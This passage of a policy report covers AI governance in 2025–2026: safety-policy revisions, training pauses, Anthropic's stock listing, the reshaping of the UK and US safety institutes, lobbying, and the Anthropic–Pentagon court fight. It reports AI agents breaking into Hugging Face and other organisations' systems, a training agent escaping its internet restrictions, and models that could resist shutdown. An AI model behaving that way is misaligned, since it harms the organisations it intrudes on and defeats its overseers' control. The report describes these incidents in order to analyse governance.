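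Semafor's headline described the revision as easing restrictions to avoid slowing development, and Transformer titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a personal blog post, says that in a June 2026 report Anthropic supported a pause only if competitors verifiably paused too. The claim in the post's title is close to Anthropic's own account. The company says it put ASL-3 safeguards in place alone "at reasonable costs", and gave up the general pledge before reaching levels where safeguards might cost much more.

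In return, Anthropic promised more disclosure. Under version 3.0 it must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some cases have outside experts review it. The company also publishes safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress. This should make it easier to see how far Anthropic falls short of what it recommends for the whole industry, but it doesn't oblige the company to stop. Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy by 8 July 2026, so anyone relying on a particular clause has to keep checking whether it has changed.

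### The pauses of 2026

If competition always defeated caution, developers wouldn't stop work on their most valuable models. In 2026 they did so several times.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company put the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release on a two-week pause. This training rewards a model for successful actions, which can also teach the model to succeed in ways nobody wanted. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold, along with a significant number of projects related to Astra and cyberattacks. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that teams would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead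 of the new monitoring at about 20%, a substantial burden for a company short of chips.

The August hold didn't last long. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026). AFP reported that the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

Anthropic's pause was narrower. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day, as 9to5Mac reported, so the pause evidently didn't stop all progress towards new products.

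OpenAI paused work on its models again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Days later it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

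OpenAI held back a finished or nearly finished model despite having strong rivals, which is the best evidence against a crude version of the claim about competition. The decision probably hurt OpenAI. In late October, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic clearly had the best available model and would keep its lead at least until OpenAI released GPT-6.2.

OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, by 19 November, about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter that day that the new Astra matched Anthropic's recent Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capability and was three points behind on another. OpenAI had said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It must have resumed at least some of the paused work, because it had to run and test the new model before selling it. But we can't tell from the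 release alone when training restarted, or whether an outsider would have agreed that the safeguards were good enough.

The pauses also do not prove that safety frameworks work. OpenAI announced the August pause while it was rewriting its framework and after its agents had attacked another company. An AI agent that ignores its instructions is dangerous, but it is also a bad product and a legal liability. A framework would face a harder test if internal evaluations suggested that a model was dangerous to other people, but customers loved it and it had caused no embarrassing incidents.

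Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. If the Financial Times was right, OpenAI broke up the group that assessed catastrophic risks in the same month as the break-in, though that doesn't necessarily mean it reduced its work on those risks.

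Google's experience gives some idea of what developers fear about delaying a model. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late while OpenAI and Anthropic released powerful new models. Several leading researchers had left Google for competitors. Demis Hassabis gave up his post as chief executive of Google DeepMind, although Google didn't attribute this to the delays. Google's chief executive told staff they had to "accelerate all this work". The article doesn't suggest that Google was late because of safety, but a company that delayed for safety could expect similar pressure.

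### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

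Both chief executives took the unusual position of publicly supporting a slowdown that could reduce their companies' growth, but they promised to take only the step that would slow them down least. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as confirming this, since the company would accept the evaluators but wanted the other steps to apply across the industry. The essay is therefore much like version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic takes the easier measures alone and makes the harder ones depend on its rivals.

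This could be a sincere attempt to solve the problem that the race models describe, since evaluators inside each company could let its rivals check how fast it is moving. By 19 November, OpenAI had what Mowshowitz called "somewhat embedded" evaluators, so Altman had at least partly kept his promise within about ten weeks.

There was less sign that companies had slowed down. By the same date, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released the two GPT-6.2 models, and Google had released two new versions of Gemini. The essay could still have slowed the development of these models. Launches ten weeks later are weak evidence against that, because work on the models may have started much earlier.

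Mowshowitz also finds a tension between the essay and Anthropic's business plan. He reads the prospectus as saying that the plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, this ability is one of the most serious thresholds, reached when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Anthropic is telling investors that it must reach this capability, though it says it can't guarantee safety on its own if it does.

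### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that they closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price of $83. The share sale and related private placements raised more than $107 billion. Altman had signalled in September that OpenAI wouldn't go ahead with its own listing amid growing safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

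Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus to risks. It told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might try to "resist shutdown". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* describes a warning that models could develop too fast for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place. These disclosures make it harder for a shareholder to claim later that a safety delay came as a surprise. But companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the disclosures don't prove that Anthropic will act cautiously.

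Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic, in its draft prospectus, called safety work "resource-intensive" with unclear returns, and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. The company gave no figure for safety spending, so investors can't check how it divides the money.

Investors won't necessarily push for less safety. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the immediate question was what "model misbehavior" would mean for the company's ability to grow. Shareholders, like customers, have good reason to want agents that obey instructions, but much less reason to pay for precautions that protect other people.

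Anthropic's directors can lawfully pay for such precautions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says this structure gives the board "legal latitude" to weigh the wider effects of decisions such as whether to deploy a system. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, the law protects directors who make informed, disinterested decisions after considering all three interests, even if shareholders lose money.

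The same latitude protects directors who decide to release a model. No law requires an independent audit of whether the company serves its purpose, and members of the public can't sue to enforce that purpose. Shareholders can sue if they own at least 2% of the stock or $2 million worth (about 24,000 shares at the offer price). But Delaware's courts have decided very few such cases, so nobody knows how much a judge would require of directors.

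OpenAI's charter is stricter on paper, because it requires the board to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security issues. But the directors also had no duty to increase profits when they dismissed Altman in 2023. Microsoft, other investors and employees who owned shares pressed for his return, and the company reinstated him five days later. A board that can legally ignore investors still has limited freedom to do so if the company can't operate without their money or its staff.

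Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote the founders, and an independent trust elects four of the seven directors. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety. Many of the people best placed to resist investors therefore have wealth that depends on the share price.

Payments owed to suppliers may limit a company's ability to delay a model for safety more than shareholder pressure does. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes $69.8 billion on purchases and leases within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. It made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter. Directors can ask shareholders to wait for a safer model, but they can't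 cancel most of Anthropic's large cloud contracts. The roughly $131 billion the company held before the share sale could cover a delay of several months, but a delay of several years would be much harder to afford unless its existing models kept selling.

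## Government priorities, lobbying and the official safety institutes

A government safety institute has no model to sell or cloud contracts to pay for, so it could study the dangers that developers have the least reason to examine. But politicians with their own interests choose its subjects, budget and director. In 2025 the British and American governments rewrote their institutes' remits within four months of each other, so one can compare what each covered before and after.

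### What the institutes covered at first

Both institutes date from November 2023, the month of the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government said its AI Safety Institute would explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI completely.

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST described as covering research on safety risks and ways to reduce them. According to *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute*, the draft guidelines the institute released in early 2025, near the end of President Biden's term, covered biological weapons but also more common harms such as child sexual abuse material.

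The institutes' published tests were narrower than their remits. When they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, they reported on biology, cyberattacks and software development, but not on bias. The published tests therefore show less change in 2025 than the remits do.

### The UK institute drops "safety"

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Fortune (2025) took this to include the spread of disinformation,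 though the government didn't use that word. The institute didn't abandon every social question, since its researchers later co-wrote a large study of how chatbots change people's political opinions.

Kyle (2025) gave his reasons in a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee. He wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and that the public expected such a body to deal with serious risks. His department would handle bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination. The announcement also gave an economic reason, which was that public confidence in AI would help growth by encouraging people to use it.

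Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The joint tests of 2024 support Hogarth's account. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes an objection from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. The government's institute may have been doing little testing for bias, but dropping that focus also removed a reason to do more. That matters because the government's institute can test some models before release, which a grant programme for fairer software can't do.

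Concern about very powerful AI remained after the change. Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute later set up the Alignment Project to fund research on such risks.

On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how Claude could improve public services. A unit separate from the institute negotiated the agreement, but the institute tests Anthropic's models, so the government was now promoting a company's products while checking them for danger. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, from the AI Now Institute, expressed more concern about the UK institute's work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory.

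### The US institute becomes CAISI

Three days before the British announcement, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reports that the US institute's staff were not invited to the summit, and that the administration then included them in its planned mass firings of probationary employees. Most of the staff were probationary because the institute was new, so these cuts would have hit it hard whatever the administration thought of its work.

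In March 2025 NIST sent new terms to the institute's research partners. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a republished Wired report, says NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. NIST also dropped work on labelling AI-made content and tracing where content came from, and asked partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* links the new terms to an executive order President Trump signed in January.

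This is direct evidence of a government telling outside researchers what to work on, or at least how to describe it, but it doesn't show that they changed their research. The partners belonged to a consortium that grew to about 280 organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST never published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, so outsiders can't compare its projects before and after March 2025.

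Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaced the institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations". CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign systems, and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

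FedScoop thought the institute's main role was "more or less the same". Five days earlier, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a different new name that still included "safety", and a draft press release that described largely the same responsibilities. The administration therefore seems to have dropped the word late, and the name is a poor guide to how much the testing changed.

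The instruction to protect American companies abroad is a more serious change. CAISI now had to test those companies' products while helping them compete, which gave it a reason to prefer finding faults in foreign models. Republican senator Ted Budd praised CAISI in a letter (Budd, 2026) for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones, and cited two evaluations, both of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI may well have been right about DeepSeek's security flaws but, as with the drug trials, the choice of what to test can mislead people even if every result is accurate.

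### Which topics left and which stayed

| Topic | UK institute after February 2025 | US body after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Priority | Priority |
| Loss of control | Kept, with new research funding | Not among the named risks |
| Bias and fairness | Left to other government programmes | "AI fairness" gone from partners' terms; some work on bias from 2026 |
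| Labelling and tracing AI-made content | Not named | Gone from partners' terms |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | New criminal misuse team | Not among the named risks |
| Foreign models | Tests of models from any country | Search for backdoors and foreign influence |

The US list of risks begins with "such as", so CAISI could study a danger that wasn't on it. But "demonstrable" is a hard standard to meet for loss of control. Before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an official could have argued that no one had demonstrated loss of control outside a laboratory.

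NIST resumed work on bias in May 2026, when it relaunched the consortium with six groups. One of them studies biased and false output with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The goal this time is to let intelligence analysts rely on language models. The research could help other people too, but a group with that goal has little reason to study whether a model treats loan applicants fairly.

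NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security. This was one of the administration's favoured subjects, so the group had probably lapsed more because of disorganisation than because of political priorities.

Members of the new consortium may use only set wording to describe it publicly. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST tells members planning an opinion article to send it the draft for clearance. The rule apparently covers only statements about the consortium, not all of a member's research, so it is milder than the review the former OpenAI employee described. But a member who wanted to criticize the consortium publicly would need permission from the agency that runs it.

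Some of the topics that lost ground are urgent in countries with no safety institute. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) describe altered audio clips and automated accounts that spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election. They found that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute, and they fear that influential states' focus on technical dangers will lead governments to overlook social and economic ones.

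### New governments, new evidence and new models

It is hard to say how much of this change was political. Trump returned to office in January 2025, models were getting better at tasks that could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and developers were beginning to sell agents that could act on their own. Any of these could be a reason to spend more on security. If the budget is fixed, more work on weapons risks means less work on other topics, such as fairness, even if no politician has a view about them.

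The UK expressly kept loss of control on its list, while the US didn't name it. Different political priorities are probably a better explanation than new evidence, because British and American officials were looking at mostly the same models and had tested some of them together.

Both governments moved in the same direction on bias, so comparing them is less useful here. Both may have been responding to the evidence about weapons, or the UK may have wanted to stay close to the US government. The timing fits the second explanation, because the UK renamed its institute days after both countries refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. A change of government explains the British shift less well, since Labour had already been in office for seven months.

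The evidence about weapons could justify moving staff from fairness to biology, but not the US administration's request that outside researchers remove "AI fairness" from a list of skills. The administration gave a political reason for that request, its opposition to "ideological bias".

### CAISI stops publishing

A change of government can't explain the reported restrictions on CAISI in 2026, because the same president was in office all year. On 2 June Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. On 26 June Budd wrote about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. He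 asked the White House to let it publish as much as possible, because open results help other researchers.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into a system could help criminals repeat the attack. But classification can also hide results that are merely embarrassing, as companies can by leaving their research unpublished. Publishing a summary without the technical details would avoid much of the danger.

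CAISI also had trouble keeping a director. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that the administration first picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the director hired in April, presumably Burns, lost the job within days. Chris Fall took over later that month and resigned in July. A Commerce Department official says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment was always temporary. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but in November the head of NIST was still filling in.

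On 29 September, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two weeks later, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

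Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The AP report gives no case of an official changing a finding, but outsiders would find it hard to notice one because the center had stopped publishing.

The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about three times the center's annual budget every day on computing for training, research and internal use. With so little money, the center can't check many frontier models without help from the companies that make them, whatever the White House wants from it.

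### How companies influence policy

Regulatory capture means that a public body comes to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how this could happen in the United States. They asked what capture would look like, which companies were influencing policy and how they did it. The experts most often named these channels:

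| Channel | How it works | Experts who named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards some problems and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct attempts to persuade | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers on whom officials rely | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials and the public can find out | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Gaining deference through prestige | 7 |
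| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

These numbers show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how much it changes policy. An interview study is useful for finding out which channels to look for, but 17 people are too few to rank them reliably. The experts mainly feared that companies would obtain no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favour some goals over others. The last outcome most resembles the changes in the institutes' remits, because a body can be strict about biological weapons while neglecting discrimination.

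There is less evidence that developers wanted the US institute to decline. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* reports that groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI pushed lawmakers to fund the institute and make it permanent. OpenAI again asked for more support for CAISI in 2026. The companies may value skilled outside testers, but they may also prefer a small federal body with voluntary agreements to a regulator that can block a release.

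People also use "regulatory capture" for the opposite complaint, that leading companies want strict rules to keep out competitors. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its strong open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball, whom critics associate with OpenAI, predicted that the administration would create regulatory risk around such models. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reacted by accusing the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition" (quoted in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*). Ball replied that he was making a prediction and speaking for himself. Sacks is a technology investor, so he too has interests in the outcome.

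### Election money

Companies and investors can also try to change who makes the rules. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It supports one national framework instead of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored his state's law on frontier AI. Even if such a fund fails to defeat a candidate, it may discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar laws.

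Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised. Both figures date from early in the campaign and don't show what either side had spent by the November elections.

Anthropic's donation may reflect its leaders' beliefs, but it could also help the company. A law that requires safety tests adds little expense for a developer that already pays for them, but more for a rival that doesn't.

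### Anthropic's draft bill

Late in 2026, a leaked draft revealed that Anthropic had been privately circulating a federal AI bill. Wiblin, a critic of the draft, describes how the government could use it to stop a company training a dangerous model:

1. The Commerce Secretary would have to approve a detailed case personally and take it to a single federal court in Washington.
2. The government would have to explain how the model could cause a catastrophe and when, show that the risk was imminent, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work.
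3. The judge would decide the case from scratch, without deferring to the regulator's opinion.
4. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it.

The government would have to win four times to stop a model for 180 days. Wiblin doubts that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would qualify, because the bill requires a "present or impending" risk.

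The draft would also prevent states from requiring developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or get independent evaluations. It would cancel most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. The draft lists the power to halt an imminently dangerous model among those states would lose, but the leaked text doesn't connect this clause to the part that overrides state law, so states would keep the power as written. Wiblin thinks the drafters probably meant to remove it.

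Congress was already considering some of these ideas. In July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, which would also override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports. According to Transformer, the bill would let the Commerce Secretary, but not the president or any other part of the federal government, suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft differs most clearly in how much the Secretary would have to prove in court.

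Anthropic had a plausible reason to want a court involved. It had been in conflict with the Trump administration for much of the year, and Wiblin accepts that hostile officials might use broad powers to extract political concessions from the company while ignoring dangerous research. But this concern doesn't explain why states should lose their powers too. He suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court, so that one federal official couldn't prevent all action.

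After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence of the draft. Amodei said it was one of the things the company could have handled better, and blamed poor communication. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws. According to Wiblin, the change would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate whether models have kill switches, but states still couldn't halt a model themselves.

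Anthropic's draft includes a procedure for stopping its own training runs, which a company opposed to all regulation wouldn't have written. But the government could rarely meet the draft's conditions for overruling Anthropic and its rivals, so the companies would still make most decisions about when to stop. The draft also seems much weaker than one would expect given Amodei's estimate, which Wiblin cites, of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly".

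### The White House accord

Developers agreed to even less in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and said they would try to stop their tools from hacking or accessing other systems "in unintended ways". The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a committee of each company's board.

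These commitments address the kind of failure that had just embarrassed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The word "intended" limits their scope, because a system designed to do something harmful could pass an audit of whether it does what its designers wanted.

The accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as "self-policing". By November his administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. The private evaluators that Amodei and Altman favour can't do this monitoring alone, because the companies can limit what the evaluators see and can dismiss them.

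Trump put a new Super Intelligence Force, led by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating federal work on AI. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that its purpose is to keep America ahead in the technology. Clayton had called AI a national security issue and rejected a pause because other countries would continue. The force's other members include Scott Kupor, who was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the government; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is responsible for protecting consumers; and Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, which buys from the AI industry.

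## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official on Trump's new force, spent the winter of 2025 to 2026 negotiating with Anthropic over what the armed forces could do with its Claude models. When the talks stalled, the government tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and defence contractors. Anthropic sued in two courts, won in one and lost in the other.

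### How developers loosened their limits on military use

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract and published AI principles promising not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it deleted that phrase but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. By the end of that summer, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

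These contracts were small for companies of this size. Anthropic's ran for two years, so even at its maximum value it would have brought in only about 2% of the company's 2025 revenue each year. Anthropic probably stood to lose much more in sales to defence contractors, which build Claude into their own products.

Anthropic had no general objection to military work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov. Anthropic let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks. Its policy for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision. The Pentagon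 knew about both limits when it gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets a government customer use a model for anything the law permits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two described above. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put the clause in every contract for AI services.

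Amodei gave Michael two reasons for the exceptions. The first, a technical one, was that Anthropic's training and testing suggested Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that in surveillance work it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The second was that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For instance, an agency might lawfully hold many separate records about a person. No official would have time to combine them, but a model could do so for millions of people.

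Better models would weaken the technical objection but not the legal one. They would make mass surveillance easier, so Anthropic might have more reason to keep that exception as Claude improved.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic didn't accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

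Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have cut Anthropic off from its cloud suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also work for the Pentagon. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to impose it.

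He made the formal determination on 3 March. Michael had written a four-page memo supporting it the day before, although he was also the official negotiating the contract. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and told him, "I think we are very close here."

### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth signed two designations under different statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. Anthropic challenged one designation, along with the orders of 27 February, before Judge Rita Lin in California. It challenged the other directly in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), which was not reviewing Lin's decision.

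| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No |
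| Free speech claim | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |
| Due process claim | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |
| Practical effect | Blocks the § 3252 designation and the wider ban | Lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without that criticism, and Lin found that it had failed to show this. Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling".

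Lin separately found that the designation violated § 3252, because Congress wrote that law to stop covert sabotage and Anthropic had argued openly about a contract. She also found that Hegseth had failed to explain why milder measures wouldn't work, and that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no warning or chance to respond. She thought the stated security concerns were a pretext, partly because officials were still discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced cyber abilities. But she left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means.

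The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* sets out the reasoning of Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority:

1. FASCSA covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product's design or operation.
2. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks.
3. This training manipulates how Claude works, whatever Anthropic's motive.
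4. The Pentagon could therefore treat Claude as a supply chain risk.

*Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Katsas had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". He thought those intentions were irrelevant. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), published by the conservative outlet RedState, notes that he called manipulation a "certainty" because Anthropic openly builds in the restrictions.

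Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive conduct because it appears in a list with sabotage and malicious functions. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

Her concern applies well beyond AI. National Law Review suggests that the government could use the majority's reading against any online software company that can cut off a customer for not paying, or against a developer that sends out software updates. If so, officials could use the law as a threat in an ordinary contract negotiation.

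### Where the courts disagree about the facts

The different statutes explain why one designation survived and the other didn't, but not why the courts disagreed about free speech. Katsas found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. He pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same period. Anthropic had kept its restrictions for two years without the Pentagon calling them a security risk, so she thought the public criticism was what had changed.

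Neither argument is decisive by itself, because the contract dispute and the public dispute became serious at about the same time. But the government also told Lin that Anthropic could still have secretly altered a model after accepting the clause. She took this as a concession that acceptance alone wouldn't have protected the company from the designation.

The courts also took different views of two incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Later, someone at Anthropic questioned the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), reports that the D.C. Circuit accepted both incidents as evidence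 that Claude might be unreliable in a crisis.

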